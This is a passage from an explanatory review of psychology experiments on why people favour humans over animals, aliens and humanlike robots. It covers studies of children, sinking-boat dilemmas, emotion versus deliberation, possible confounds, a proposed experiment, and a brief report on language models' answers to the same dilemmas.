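Social norms are another possible explanation. People commonly kill animals for food and sport, while torturing animals is widely condemned. This alone may make killing an animal seem less shocking, whatever people believe about the value of its life. Myers and colleagues found that people judged torture to be worse than killing for both farmed and non-farmed animals, but that the difference was larger for non-farmed animals. Norms and speciesism are hard to separate, since a preference for humans may be partly why these norms exist.

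### Preferences about lives and preferences about pain

People protect humans more than animals even when only pain is at stake. In Study 6, Caviola and colleagues told 200 Oxford students about planned experiments on 50 young pigs or 50 human infants, which would help thousands of others of the same kind. The experiments could be painful but would have no lasting effects. Students considered them more justified on pigs (5.39 out of 7) than on infants (4.34; d = 0.67). When invited to write arguments for a campaign against the research, 38% did so for the infants and 19% for the pigs. They also donated an average of 52 pence of their £3 payment for the infants and 21 pence for the pigs.

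The students' beliefs about how much pigs and infants suffer could explain this difference. Such beliefs don't so easily explain the donations described at the start, where Americans gave far more to severely disabled humans than to chimpanzees despite rating the two groups' capacity for suffering about equally. So species probably matters for pain as well, at least when people decide whom to help. It may matter less when they judge a torturer, because condemning cruelty to an animal takes no help away from a human.

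Experimenters must also hold different things equal when they compare pain and when they compare death. For a brief pain, it may be enough that both individuals feel it equally strongly and for equally long. Death also takes away a future, so two individuals with the same mind may lose different amounts by dying. A human usually has more years ahead than a chimpanzee, and may have more relationships and plans that depend on living among other humans. Someone who accepts that the two minds are the same might still save the human from a lethal disease because of these losses. But these losses cannot explain a preference for sparing the human, rather than the chimpanzee, an equal pain.

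People can also value human life more than animal life while giving equal weight to equal pain. Myers and colleagues point out that vets routinely euthanize suffering animals, while euthanasia remains controversial for humans, even though humans, unlike animals, can consent to it. Someone who wants to euthanize a suffering animal may care about its pain as much as a human's but still think its life matters less.

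## Age, numbers and other conditions that weaken the preference

Adults answered all the dilemmas described so far, and most of the rescue dilemmas involved one human and one nonhuman. Children put humans first less often than adults do, and adults do so less often when several animals would die in the human's place. If the preference is weak in children, people may partly learn it as they grow up. If a handful of monkeys can outweigh it, most people do not give humans absolute priority.

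### Children, dogs and pigs

Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2020), in *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do*, told 207 children aged 5 to 9 and 222 American adults about two sinking boats, one carrying people and the other carrying dogs or pigs. None of the passengers could swim. One boat always had a single passenger, and the other had 1, 2, 10 or 100. Participants chose which boat to save or answered "can't decide".

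When each boat had one passenger, 85% of adults saved the person over the dog and 8% saved the dog. Among children, 35% saved the person, 28% saved the dog and the rest could not decide. Children cared less about pigs, but only 57% saved the person over the pig, compared with 93% of adults. With 100 dogs on the other boat, 71% of children saved the dogs, while 61% of adults still saved the one person. (The paper's abstract says that "almost all adults" did so, which overstates the result for dogs.)

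To combine the answers into one score, the researchers gave each choice a weight of log₂(2x), where x is the larger number of passengers. Saving one person over one dog earned 1 point, over two dogs 2 points, over ten dogs 4.32 and over 100 dogs 7.64. The highest possible score was 14.96, and zero meant a participant valued people and animals equally. Adults averaged 9.89 for people over dogs and 12.3 for people over pigs. Children averaged 4.58 for people over pigs and 0.24 for people over dogs, which was not significantly different from zero.

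The pattern remained when Wilks and colleagues left out children who may simply have picked the boat with more on it, such as those who saved ten plates over a person, and the age gap was already large with one passenger on each boat. To test whether children were expressing a moral view or just a fondness for dogs, a second study asked 61 children and 64 adults what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. Children's scores rose slightly, to 1.74 for dogs and 5.15 for pigs, but were still far below those of adults.

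The gap does not seem to come from different beliefs about animal minds, since children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent people, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel. However, the researchers did not match the capacities of the people and animals, so adults might give more weight than children either to species or to intelligence, which both age groups thought people had more of.

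### The magical snowfall

In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a story simple enough for a six-year-old. In the story, a magical snowfall made some people and some monkeys much smarter and others much less smart, and their descendants inherited the change. Participants saw a picture of people and monkeys, each coloured green or purple. One colour marked the "really smart" ones, who could speak, solve difficult puzzles and plan for the future, and the other marked the "less smart" ones, who could do none of these things.

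The researchers told participants that the smart person and the smart monkey were equally smart, and that the less smart person and monkey were too. They also said that everyone in the story could feel emotions and physical pain equally and could easily survive on their own. They included this last detail to stop children from favouring an animal because it seemed helpless. They excluded from the analysis anyone who got a comprehension question wrong a second time after hearing the correct answer.

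Participants then decided which of two sinking boats to save. Saving the person scored −1, "can't decide" scored 0 and saving the monkey scored +1. An average of −1 would mean that everyone saved the person, and an average of 0 would mean that equal numbers saved the person and the monkey. The scale records which way people chose but not how strongly they felt, so its averages can't be compared with those on the seven-point scale.

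The American sample had 122 participants (64 adults and 58 children), and the Spanish sample had 185 (91 adults and 94 children). All the children were between 6 and 10 years old, but the Spanish children were older on average (8.5 years, compared with 6.7 for the American children). The table gives the average scores when each boat had one passenger.

| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
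|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart person or smart monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less smart person or less smart monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Smart person or less smart monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Less smart person or smart monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| Smart person or "super smart" monkey | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

When the person and the monkey were equally smart, adults in both countries clearly favoured the person, while children favoured the person much less or not at all. For the smart pair, the difference between adults and children was medium to large in the United States (d = 0.74) and medium in Spain (d = 0.55). This suggests that caring more about intelligence is not the only way adults differ from children. Caviola and colleagues conclude that children are less speciesist than adults.

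Results for the super smart monkey, which was cleverer than any person, support this conclusion. When it replaced the smart monkey, average responses moved towards the monkey by 0.42 points among American adults, 0.55 among American children, 0.51 among Spanish adults and 0.63 among Spanish children. The extra intelligence therefore shifted children's and adults' preferences by about the same amount. But because children had started with a weaker preference for the person, they ended up favouring the monkey, while adults slightly favoured the person or were close to neutral.

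The evidence on how much children care about intelligence is less consistent when both passengers belong to the same species. Spanish children preferred the smarter of two people and the smarter of two monkeys, as adults in both countries did. American children showed no significant preference in either case. The researchers therefore leave open whether children also give somewhat less weight to intelligence than adults do.

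### What the children chose

An average near zero could mean that most children could not decide, or that they disagreed with one another. The paper does not report how many participants gave each answer for the smart person and the equally smart monkey, but these counts can be calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Group | Saved the person | Could not decide | Saved the monkey |
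|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 42 (66%) | 20 (31%) | 2 (3%) |
| US children | 21 (36%) | 24 (41%) | 13 (22%) |
| Spanish adults | 58 (64%) | 30 (33%) | 3 (3%) |
| Spanish children | 50 (53%) | 11 (12%) | 33 (35%) |

Hardly any adults saved the monkey. Those who did not save the person nearly always said they could not decide, much like the participants in the chimpanzee studies who called the two choices equally right. But many children saved the monkey, including about a third of those in Spain.

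Caviola and colleagues mention that children may be more inclined than adults to treat the two sides of any dilemma equally. This might explain some of the American results, but not the Spanish ones, because Spanish children were undecided much less often than Spanish adults. Careless answers would also pull an average towards zero, but they would not produce a clear preference for the super smart monkey, which about two-thirds of the children in each country saved.

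Oddly, American children leaned slightly towards a less smart monkey over a smart person (0.12), but slightly towards the person when the monkey was smart (−0.14). The researchers suggest that the less smart monkey may have seemed especially vulnerable, even though the children were told it could look after itself. The difference was not significant and did not appear in Spain, so it may be due to chance.

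### Learning to put humans first

Wilks and colleagues suggest that children may acquire adults' strong preference for humans from the society around them. Young children in cities mostly meet animals as pets and characters in stories, and many know little about meat production or animal experiments. They may come to see humans as special when they learn how adults use animals. If so, the preference might be weaker in a society where fewer people ate meat.

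The evidence for this is indirect. Between the ages of 5 and 9, older children did not favour humans significantly more than younger ones did, so any change probably comes later, perhaps in adolescence. A change at that age could come from ordinary maturation rather than learning. Both studies also compared children with adults at a single time, so part of the gap could be a difference between generations. In the earlier study, older adults favoured people over dogs more than younger adults did, which Wilks and colleagues think may reflect changing attitudes to animal welfare.

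The samples and procedures also limit the conclusion. Caviola and colleagues found similar results in the United States and Spain, and cite a study in Poland with the same age difference, but all three countries are Western. The American adults answered online and the Spanish adults in person, while a researcher read the story to the American children. The children may have felt more pressure to give an answer they thought the researcher would like.

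### One person or five monkeys

In Spain, the researchers also asked participants to choose between one passenger and five. This tests whether people give humans only finite extra weight or absolute priority, meaning that no number of monkeys could outweigh one person.

Suppose someone thinks one person counts for as much as w equally smart monkeys. They should save the person when there are fewer than w monkeys on the other boat and save the monkeys when there are more. If they think people and monkeys count equally, w is 1. If they give people absolute priority, w is infinite, and they should save the person however many monkeys there are.

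The table shows what the 91 Spanish adults chose when everyone was smart. The counts are again worked out from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Choice | Saved the person | Could not decide | Saved the monkey or monkeys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person or one monkey | 58 (64%) | 30 (33%) | 3 (3%) | −0.60 |
| One person or five monkeys | 30 (33%) | 16 (18%) | 45 (49%) | 0.16 |

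When the other boat held five monkeys instead of one, the average rose by 0.76 points to 0.16, so the average preference for the person disappeared somewhere between one monkey and five. A straight line between the two results reaches zero at about four monkeys, but the researchers did not ask about two, three or four, and the real change may not be linear. The balance point could also be a little above five, because 0.16 is not significantly different from zero in a sample of this size (p of about .08). For less smart passengers, the average rose from −0.56 to 0.01, which puts the balance point at about five.

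Fifty-eight adults favoured the person over one monkey, but only 30 participants saved the person over five monkeys. At least 28 of the 58 therefore changed their answer, so they preferred the person without giving people absolute priority. Some of the 30 may give people absolute priority, but others might have changed their minds at ten monkeys or at 100.

The average doesn't show that a typical Spanish adult thinks one person is worth about four monkeys, because it may combine groups with different views. For example, a group of 100 people might include 42 who would save a person over any number of monkeys and 58 who value people and monkeys equally. If saving the person is scored −1, being unable to decide 0 and saving the monkeys +1, the average is −0.42 with one monkey, when the 58 can't decide, and +0.16 with five, when they save the monkeys. The average crosses zero between one and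 five monkeys, although nobody in the group thinks a person is worth two, three or four of them.

If "can't decide" means that the two sides seem equal, 58 of the 91 adults had a w above 1 and 30 had a w above 5, so the median adult valued a person more than one equally smart monkey but not more than five. However, some participants may have been undecided because they found the choice too upsetting.

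Some people may also not think in terms of weights. When Spanish adults chose between one smart person and five less smart people, about 62 saved the five, 14 saved the smart person and 15 could not decide. Few of those 14 can have thought one smart person was worth more than five others. They may have cared about intelligence and ignored the numbers, and participants who saved one person over five monkeys may have ignored the numbers too.

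The balance point also seems to depend heavily on the scenario. In the study by Wilks and colleagues, most American adults saved one person over 100 dogs. They may have thought people were more intelligent and more able to suffer, which could explain some of the contrast with the Spanish results. But a difference in intelligence alone does not bring the Spanish answers close to the American ones, since only about 52% of Spanish adults saved one smart person over five less smart monkeys. The story's assurance that everyone feels pain equally, the kind of animal, the country and how the researchers recruited people could all have contributed to the contrast.

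Spanish children also favoured the monkeys more when there were five of them, with their score rising from −0.18 to 0.37. Their answers no longer differed significantly from adults' answers, which Caviola and colleagues find hard to interpret. Children gave people less extra weight than adults did, but they may also have given less weight to numbers, and the two differences may have partly cancelled out. When all the passengers were people, adults clearly preferred five less smart people to one smart one (0.53), while the children's preference was weak and not significant (0.17).

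### Thinking emotionally or deliberately

In three studies, Caviola and Capraro's *Liking but Devaluing Animals* (2020) found that participants favoured humans over animals less when they relied on emotion than when they relied on reason. The researchers encouraged some participants to rely on emotion and others to rely on reason, telling each group that many people believe this leads to good decisions. The result counts against the idea that people favour humans out of an instinctive loyalty that weakens when they stop to think.

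In three studies, participants favoured humans less when they relied on emotion than when they relied on reason. In the first, some of the 660 participants chose between a human and a chimpanzee "with a very high level of intelligence". On a seven-point scale, those who relied on reason leaned towards the human by 2.42 points, and those who relied on emotion by 1.97. In the second study, participants said how they would divide $100 between a charity for humans and one for animals. They gave about $73 to humans when relying on reason and $55 when relying on emotion. The third study used chimpanzees, elephants and pigs and several kinds of choice, and the lean towards humans was 2.17 points with reason and 1.70 with emotion.

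The preference for dogs over pigs changed in the other direction and was stronger when participants relied on emotion. Caviola and Capraro suggest that people who rely on emotion favour the beings they like, and that people who rely on reason favour the beings they think have higher moral status. In the second study, participants liked humans and animals about equally but thought that humans should matter more. They liked dogs much more than pigs but thought that the two should matter almost equally.

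This explanation fits the third study less well. Participants in that study liked humans considerably more than the animals, by 1.45 points from the midpoint, and the difference in moral status was only slightly larger, at 1.61 points. Relying on liking instead of moral status should therefore have changed their preference for humans little, yet emotion reduced it by about as much as in the first study.

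Caviola and Capraro point out that participants may have given the answers they considered emotional or rational, so it is also uncertain how much the instructions changed the way people thought. However, in a supplementary study without instructions, people who reported thinking deliberatively were also more speciesist than those who reported thinking emotionally.

None of the three studies matched the mental capacities of the humans and animals. A very intelligent chimpanzee may still be much less intelligent than a human, and the charities in the second study helped "humans" or "animals". People who relied on reason may have thought more about the remaining differences in mental capacity. So the experiments show that emotion can weaken the overall preference for humans, but not that it weakens the effect of species membership itself.

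Being told to rely on reason is also different from being given a reason to change one's mind. Caviola and Capraro propose testing whether moral arguments against speciesism reduce the preference. Neither their experiments nor the matched-capacity studies by Caviola and colleagues test this, or any other way of persuading people to value a human and an equally capable animal equally. The differences by age and number show when the preference is weaker, but not how to weaken it in someone who has it.

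### Differences between adults

The preference also varies among adults. In the chimpanzee studies by Caviola and colleagues, it was stronger in people with higher scores on the Speciesism Scale. Caviola, Everett and Faber report that these scores also predict people's food choices and how much money and time they give to help animals, even after accounting for related measures of attitudes. However, these choices did not hold mental capacities equal.

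Vegetarians and vegans value animals more than meat-eaters do, but they also rate animals' mental abilities higher. In *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern*, Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) asked 41 British students to rate the mental abilities of various animals from 0 to 200. For eight animals, including pigs, chickens, dogs and horses, vegetarians and vegans gave an average rating of 118, and meat-eaters gave 98. In a second study, vegetarians and vegans also gave animals higher moral standing and distinguished less between popular animals, such as butterflies, and unpopular ones, such as wasps.

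Hankins and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between a human and an animal with the same capacities, so vegetarians might give less weight to species, or they might apply the same principles as everyone else but have a higher estimate of what animals can think and feel. Giving both groups the snowfall story would help distinguish these explanations. It is also unclear whether vegetarianism causes the difference or results from it, and the link between Speciesism Scale scores and beliefs about animals' minds has the same problem.

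In the first study by Wilks and colleagues, children who regularly spent time with dogs favoured dogs over people on average (−2.26), while other children favoured people (2.40). Adults with regular contact also favoured people less than other adults did, but the difference was smaller (9.10 against 11.83). Living with a dog may make people value dogs more, or families who already value dogs may be more likely to have one. The study did not match capacities either, and regular contact with dogs may change what people believe about a dog's mind.

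### Language models' answers to the same dilemmas

In *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* (2026), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues gave eight language models the medicine dilemmas with humans and chimpanzees. When the human and the chimpanzee had equal capacities, all eight models answered at the midpoint, whereas people had clearly favoured the human. When the chimpanzee was more capable, six models favoured it and two stayed at the midpoint, whereas people had still leaned towards the human. But in the sinking-boat dilemmas, which did not mention capacities, the models nearly always chose to save one human over even 100 dogs or pigs, and favoured humans more strongly than adults did. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models' answers depend more on mental capacity than on species. However, the wording of the medicine dilemmas draws attention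 to capacity, and it may have affected the models' answers only because of this. The published questionnaires were probably in the models' training data, so the answers may also partly reflect what researchers have written about these dilemmas. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, and later models may answer differently.

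## Other explanations for the remaining preference

When researchers describe a human and a nonhuman being as having equal mental capacities, they attribute any remaining preference for the human to species membership. If participants think the two beings differ in some other way that matters, the researchers wrongly count the effect of that difference as an effect of species membership.

The same problem arises in many survey experiments. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) points out that people who learn one fact about an imaginary case also change their beliefs about other facts. For example, calling a country a democracy affects where people think it is. Participants who read the word "chimpanzee" may likewise think of a short life, a zoo or a dangerous bite. The paper found that stating background details corrects people's beliefs about those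 details and closely related ones, but not about everything else. Telling participants that a chimpanzee is as clever as a human may therefore not change how long they expect it to live.

### Doubting the stated facts

People often don't take the facts of a moral dilemma as given. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies in which 968 participants were explicitly told what an action would lead to. Participants still relied on their own estimates of how likely those outcomes were, and the estimates influenced their moral judgements. Ryazanov and colleagues warn that two dilemmas may seem to differ morally only because people find the stated outcome more likely in one than in the other.

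*Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (Shou, Olney and colleagues, 2020) found a similar link. In the first study, 84 people answered 18 dilemmas about killing one person to save five, then estimated how likely each outcome was. The estimates were associated with the choices, though some participants may have adjusted their estimates to justify what they had already chosen. But in a second study, people were less willing to kill the one person when the text said that an outcome "will" happen than when it gave the probability as 100%. Some people apparently understand "will" as a prediction rather than a guarantee.

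This could also happen in the medicine dilemma. Suppose a participant values a human and a chimpanzee equally, but thinks the medicine has a 90% chance of curing the human and a 60% chance of curing the chimpanzee. The participant would save the human because the medicine is more likely to work, but the researchers would count the answer as a preference based on species.

Far-fetched scenarios may also change how people reason. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* reports that people are less willing to break moral rules for a better outcome when a dilemma is implausible. In *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, the effect was small (average responses were 3.53 for implausible actions and 3.91 for plausible ones, with higher scores favouring the better outcome). If people fall back on familiar rules such as "save the human" when a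 story seems unreal, the preference should be stronger in less realistic scenarios. Instead, it was somewhat weaker for chimpanzees with human or superhuman minds than for the more realistic chimpanzees in Study 1a, and weaker still for aliens. These scenarios differ in other ways too, so the comparison is rough.

The studies by Ryazanov, Shou and their colleagues are about whether people believe stated outcomes, not stated mental capacities. The sliders in Study 1a are more direct evidence about capacities. Caviola and colleagues excluded 41 people because of their ratings, but the results followed the same pattern with or without them. Of the 250 people in the final sample, 193 (77%) favoured the human when both individuals had lower capacities. With the 41 included, a clear majority would have favoured the human however those people had answered, ranging from 66% if none of them had done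 so to 80% if all had.

The sliders cannot detect everyone who had doubts, since a participant could repeat what the text had said. But mild doubts would not explain why 66% of participants saved the human when the chimpanzee was more capable. To save the human, someone who cared only about capacity would have to believe that a chimpanzee with some language and self-awareness was less mentally capable than a human with neither.

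In Study 2, which had no sliders for individuals, participants preferred humans over typically advanced Atlans about equally strongly whether both individuals had basic minds or advanced ones. Doubts about clever aliens should mainly affect the choice between advanced individuals. However, participants may also have doubted that any human has a mind as basic as a monkey's, which could have produced the preference in the choice between basic ones.

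### Denying animals' minds

Some people may rate an animal's mind lower because this makes them more comfortable eating it. Many people love some animals and eat others, and this inconsistency can make them uncomfortable. According to research reviewed by Caviola and colleagues, they unconsciously reduce the discomfort by denying that the animals they eat can suffer much, which psychologists call de-mentalizing. They do this more for animals they regard as food than for pets, and it leads them to give food animals a lower moral status.

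Caviola and colleagues think speciesism lowers an animal's moral status in two ways. People value the animal less because of its species, and they also underrate its mind, which makes them value it even less. Excluding people who rate the chimpanzee's mind lower than the human's removes the second effect.

Suppose 100 people read about a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental capacities and choose which to save. Eighty accept that the capacities are equal, and 60 of them save the human. The other 20 deny it, and all of them save the human. Excluding those 20 lowers the share who save the human from 80% to 75%.

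Both figures are correct, but only the 75% describes how people choose when they accept that the two minds are equal, which is what matters for deciding whether they value species in itself. The 80% includes the choices people make when they are told the minds are equal, whether or not they believe it. It is the better guide to how the public would treat a real chimpanzee with a human mind, because some people would refuse to believe in its abilities.

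The 75% may also underestimate how many of all 100 people would choose the human if they accepted that the minds were equal. If the deniers underrate chimpanzees because they already value them less, they might favour the human more often than the others even after accepting this. Excluding them would then leave a group less speciesist than the original 100.

In Study 1a, nobody knows how many of the 41 excluded people were denying the chimpanzee's abilities for this reason.

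### Finer differences between equal minds

A small calculation shows how imagined differences in particular abilities could lead someone to favour the human. Suppose someone gives a human 8 out of 10 for moral judgement and 4 for practical reasoning, and gives a chimpanzee 4 and 8. Both average 6. But if this person gives moral judgement three times as much weight, the results are:

human: 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7

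chimpanzee: 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5

This person would save the human because of a difference in mental capacity, even though both beings would get the same rating on a single slider for overall capacity.

The lower-capacity dilemma in Study 1a is good evidence against this explanation. Neither individual in it could judge right from wrong, yet the preference was just as strong as when both had a basic moral sense.

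Caviola and colleagues raise the possibility that people think even severely impaired humans have certain finer-grained capacities that give them a higher moral status. They cite work by the philosophers Jaworska and Tannenbaum as an example of this kind of view, and leave it to future research to test whether ordinary people share it.

The magical snowfall story did not mention conscience or kindness, so participants could more easily have imagined such differences between the person and the animal. Caviola and colleagues list perceived goodness and harmfulness among the factors they did not control for. An adult who pictured a clever monkey as selfish or dangerous might have saved the person for that reason.

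### Lifespan, wellbeing and losses to others

Caviola and colleagues also did not make the person and the monkey equal in lifespan or wellbeing. Someone who wants to save as many years of life as possible would choose the longer-lived human even if they gave no weight to species.

Lifespan might also help explain why people favoured humans more strongly over monkeys than over Atlans. Participants knew roughly how long monkeys live but had no reason to think that Atlans die young. Caviola and colleagues did not report asking participants how long they thought either species lived. However, the dilemmas' instructions mentioned treating illness and relieving pain as well as saving lives, and lifespan matters less for relieving pain.

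People may also expect a human to have a better life than an animal with the same mind. Hopster suggests that human culture makes individual lives richer, because people benefit from the education, healthcare, art and science that earlier generations built up. A chimpanzee with a human mind might have little access to these things and no other chimpanzee to discuss them with. Hopster also points out that someone can look like a speciesist in a survey if they accept that similar interests count equally but think human and animal interests are rarely similar enough.

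The human may also have relatives who would grieve, or a job that other people depend on. A chimpanzee that scientists keep for research may have neither. But differences in culture, family and work are less convincing explanations when the alternative is a typically advanced Atlan. Participants read that such Atlans take part in culture and politics, so they could easily imagine them with families and jobs. Participants still leaned towards the human by about one point.

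The experiment with human and Atlan rescuers is stronger evidence against many of these explanations. A human's longer life, happier future or grieving family would be a reason for any rescuer to save the human, so participants should have told an Atlan rescuer to do so too. Instead, they leaned towards saving the Atlan. By the earlier estimate, only about 0.3 points of the preference did not depend on the rescuer's species. Any effects of doubts about the Atlan's mind, imagined finer abilities, longer life and grief would be part of this 0.3, along with any belief that humans are worth more. The total of these effects could exceed 0.3 points only if other effects partly cancelled them out.

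Usefulness is an exception, because humans may be more useful to humans and Atlans more useful to Atlans. These explanations could also account for more of the preference for humans over chimpanzees, about 0.5 points of which did not depend on the rescuer.

People may also favour beings who look and behave like themselves. Caviola and colleagues cite research in which people reacted more positively to animals that seemed more similar to humans. Participants in Study 4 considered Atlans and monkeys about equally similar to humans, so similarity can't explain why they favoured Atlans over monkeys, but it could explain part of the preference for humans over both. Researchers could test this by varying how humanlike an alien looks while keeping its mind the same.

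### Duty and social expectations

People who value a human's life no more than a nonhuman's might still save the human out of a duty other than loyalty to their own species. They might think that the law requires this, or that they could never justify the other choice to the human's family. The studies mostly asked whom someone "should" save, so an answer may reflect any of these duties.

Participants may also choose the answer they think others will approve of. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, since their studies used only self-reports. They also speculate that people make moral choices partly to show that they would be good cooperation partners. Because the people they want to impress are always human, putting humans first could make a good impression. Letting an Atlan save its own kind could also make a good impression, because it seems fair.

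The donations described at the start involved real money, which is some evidence that people also favour humans outside hypothetical dilemmas. However, the money came from the researchers, and participants knew the researchers would see how they divided it.

### The people who took part

The choice of participants limits how far the results apply to other people, though it cannot explain why these participants favoured humans. Caviola and colleagues recruited American online workers who had completed at least 500 tasks, with an approval rate above 96%. Many had probably taken similar surveys before, and experienced participants may answer moral dilemmas differently from people who have never seen one.

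The snowfall study suggests that the use of paid online participants did not create the preference. Caviola and colleagues recruited the Spanish adults through convenience sampling, tested them in person and did not pay them. When the person and the monkey were both smart, these adults favoured the person about as strongly as the American adults, who answered online for $2.

The two countries also differ in how people treat animals. The researchers note that vegetarianism is more common in the United States, while cured ham and bullfighting are part of Spanish culture. But both countries are Western, as are the others in the studies described so far. People in countries with long vegetarian traditions might favour humans less, or just as much but for different reasons.

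### An experiment to separate the explanations

A single experiment with four groups could separate most of these explanations. Every participant would choose between a human and a typically advanced Atlan, both with advanced minds, so that neither individual nor species-typical capacity would favour the human. Each group would receive a different version:

- **Told:** A human must choose whom to treat. Participants read that the human and Atlan patients have the same mental capacities, much as in Study 2.
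- **Shown:** Participants first read an anonymous interview with each patient and rate the patients' language, planning, moral judgement and emotions. They then learn which patient is the human. A computer decides this at random, so each interview belongs to the human for about half of the participants.
- **Equal futures:** This is the same as Shown, but both patients also have 40 years left to live, equally happy lives, the same job and no close relatives. The treatment has a 100% chance of working for either patient.
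- **Outside rescuer:** This is the same as Equal futures, but the rescuer is a Bredlan, who belongs to neither patient's species.

The table shows whom participants would favour on average if a single explanation accounted for the whole preference.

| Explanation | Told | Shown | Equal futures | Outside rescuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts about the Atlan's mind, or imagined finer differences | The human | Neither | Neither | Neither |
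| Unequal futures, or doubts about the treatment | The human | The human | Neither | Neither |
| Loyalty or duty to one's own species | The human | The human | The human | Neither |
| Belief that humans count for more whoever is choosing | The human | The human | The human | The human |

After making their choice, participants in the Told group would also rate both patients on the four abilities. Someone who doubted that the minds were equal would give the Atlan lower ratings overall. Someone who imagined finer differences would give both patients similar totals but rate them differently on particular abilities.

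Motivated denial could produce a preference for the human in every group, because people could lower their opinion of the Atlan's mind after learning its species. To detect this, the researchers would ask participants in the last three groups to rate the patients again after their choice. A lower second rating would not prove a motive, since someone might honestly suspect that Atlans only imitate human conversation. The researchers could therefore tell half of each group that humans farm Atlans for food. If people deny that animals have minds in order to justify eating them, ratings should fall further in that half. The researchers would not exclude anyone because of their ratings, and would report results both for everyone and for those who accepted that the minds were equal.

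The experiment could not easily show whether participants believed that humans count for more or wanted to give an acceptable answer, since either would lead to a preference for the human in all four groups. Researchers could reduce the pressure to give an acceptable answer with a randomised method that hides each person's true answer but still reveals the group's average.

Several explanations probably contribute, so the preference would shrink from one group to the next. The size of each drop would suggest how much each explanation matters. If the estimate from the earlier experiment with Atlan rescuers is right, the largest drop would come when the Bredlan becomes the rescuer. If answers vary as much as in Study 2 (a standard deviation of about 1.5), the researchers would need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.3 points. They could then repeat the experiment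 outside the West to see whether the preference and the reasons for it are the same there.

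## Robots and digital minds described as humanlike

Someone who doubts that an invented alien is as clever as a human will probably still assume that it can feel pain, but many people don't assume this about machines. Even when an experimenter writes that a robot has the same mental capacities as a person, participants who think machines feel nothing will picture a clever device without feelings. They then see a choice between a human who can suffer and a machine that can't, so their preference for the human doesn't show how they would treat a machine that they believed could feel.

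### Sentience scepticism and substratism

A digital mind is a computer system with subjective experience. A simulated human brain would be one if it felt things as the original brain did. (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, use the term more widely, for AI systems that appear to have mental faculties such as reasoning and emotion.)

People might value a humanlike robot or digital mind less than a human because of sentience scepticism, the doubt that it feels anything. This doubt is about facts, and someone who has it can consistently think that a machine that did feel would matter as much as a person. Another possible reason is substratism, which means giving a being less moral weight only because it is digital or artificial and not biological. Substratists would favour the human even if they were certain that the machine felt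 the same pain.

Suppose 100 people read that a person and a simulated person feel pain equally, and must choose which one to save. Sixty don't believe the text and save the person. The other 40 believe it and flip a coin, so about 20 of them also save the person. Scepticism then explains the whole preference for the human. If all 100 had believed the text and 80 had still saved the person, scepticism would explain none of it. About 80% save the human in both cases, so researchers also have to ask participants what they think the machine can feel.

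The next table shows whom each principle favours among participants who accept that both individuals feel equally and are equally capable in other ways.

| Choice | Equal weight for equal minds | Substratism | Species membership alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or humanlike robot | Neither | The human | The human |
| Human or simulated human | Neither | The human | Depends on whether a simulated human counts as human |
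| Alien or simulated alien | Neither | The alien | Neither |

People who doubt that robots or digital minds have humanlike mental capacities, but would give equal weight to equal minds, belong in the first column once they lose their doubts. A preference for a human over a robot could come from substratism, which is a preference based on what a being is made of, or from the preference people showed for humans over equally capable aliens. A choice between two aliens that differ only in what they are made of avoids this problem because neither is human.

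### Robots that pass as human

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, interviewed people about imaginary robots. Most preferred humans, even after hearing that the robots would be indistinguishable from humans in every way. Many eventually gave biology as the reason and said that being a living organism has value in itself, which is close to substratism. But they also said that robots lack consciousness, empathy, a soul and the ability to experience meaning. People who give both reasons may not know which matters more to them.

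The researchers then ran six experiments. In most of them, participants saw a picture of a person, and some read that she was human while others read that the picture showed an advanced robot. A difference in looks therefore can't explain the results in the table. All scores are out of 10.

| Study | Participants | Measure | Human | Humanlike robot | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | Comfort with meeting them | 7.01 | 5.67 | 0.54 |
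| 2 | 301 | Comfort with shopping at their pharmacy | 9.11 | 5.35 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 301 | Consciousness and soul | 8.60 | 1.68 | 2.95 |
| 3 | 201 | Rating of their service in a shop | 6.83 | 5.27 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 201 | Consciousness, soul, empathy and meaning | 7.01 | 1.72 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 610 | Rating of their service in a shop | 6.44 | 5.67 | 0.30 |

(The numbers of participants in Studies 1, 2 and 5 include a third group. In Studies 1 and 2, that group saw a present-day robot and felt less comfortable than the other groups.)

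The differences in comfort and service vary a lot in size, but participants consistently thought that the robot had almost no inner life. In Study 3, they also rated how much the employee was a living organism. The less alive the robot seemed, the less consciousness and empathy they thought it had, and the worse they rated its service. After the researchers controlled for these beliefs, whether the employee was a robot no longer predicted the service rating. This fits the researchers' view that people deny robots an inner life because robots are not biological. However, they measured these beliefs and did not vary them, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain.

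To change what people believed, Study 4 had 200 participants watch a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, then write about why the argument was likely to be true. Belief that robots could eventually be conscious averaged 6.36 in the first group and 3.02 in the second. The first group also said they would feel more comfortable with a robot working in a shop (5.11 against 3.88) or a restaurant (5.19 against 3.71), and were more interested in having one as a companion (3.50 against 1.87). In the first group, 50% gave a dollar of research money to an organisation that promotes humanlike robots, compared with 40% in the second, but this difference was not significant.

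In Study 5, the extra group first rated the employee believing she was human, then learned that she was a robot and answered again. Their average rating of the service fell to 5.53, about the same as that of people who had known from the start.

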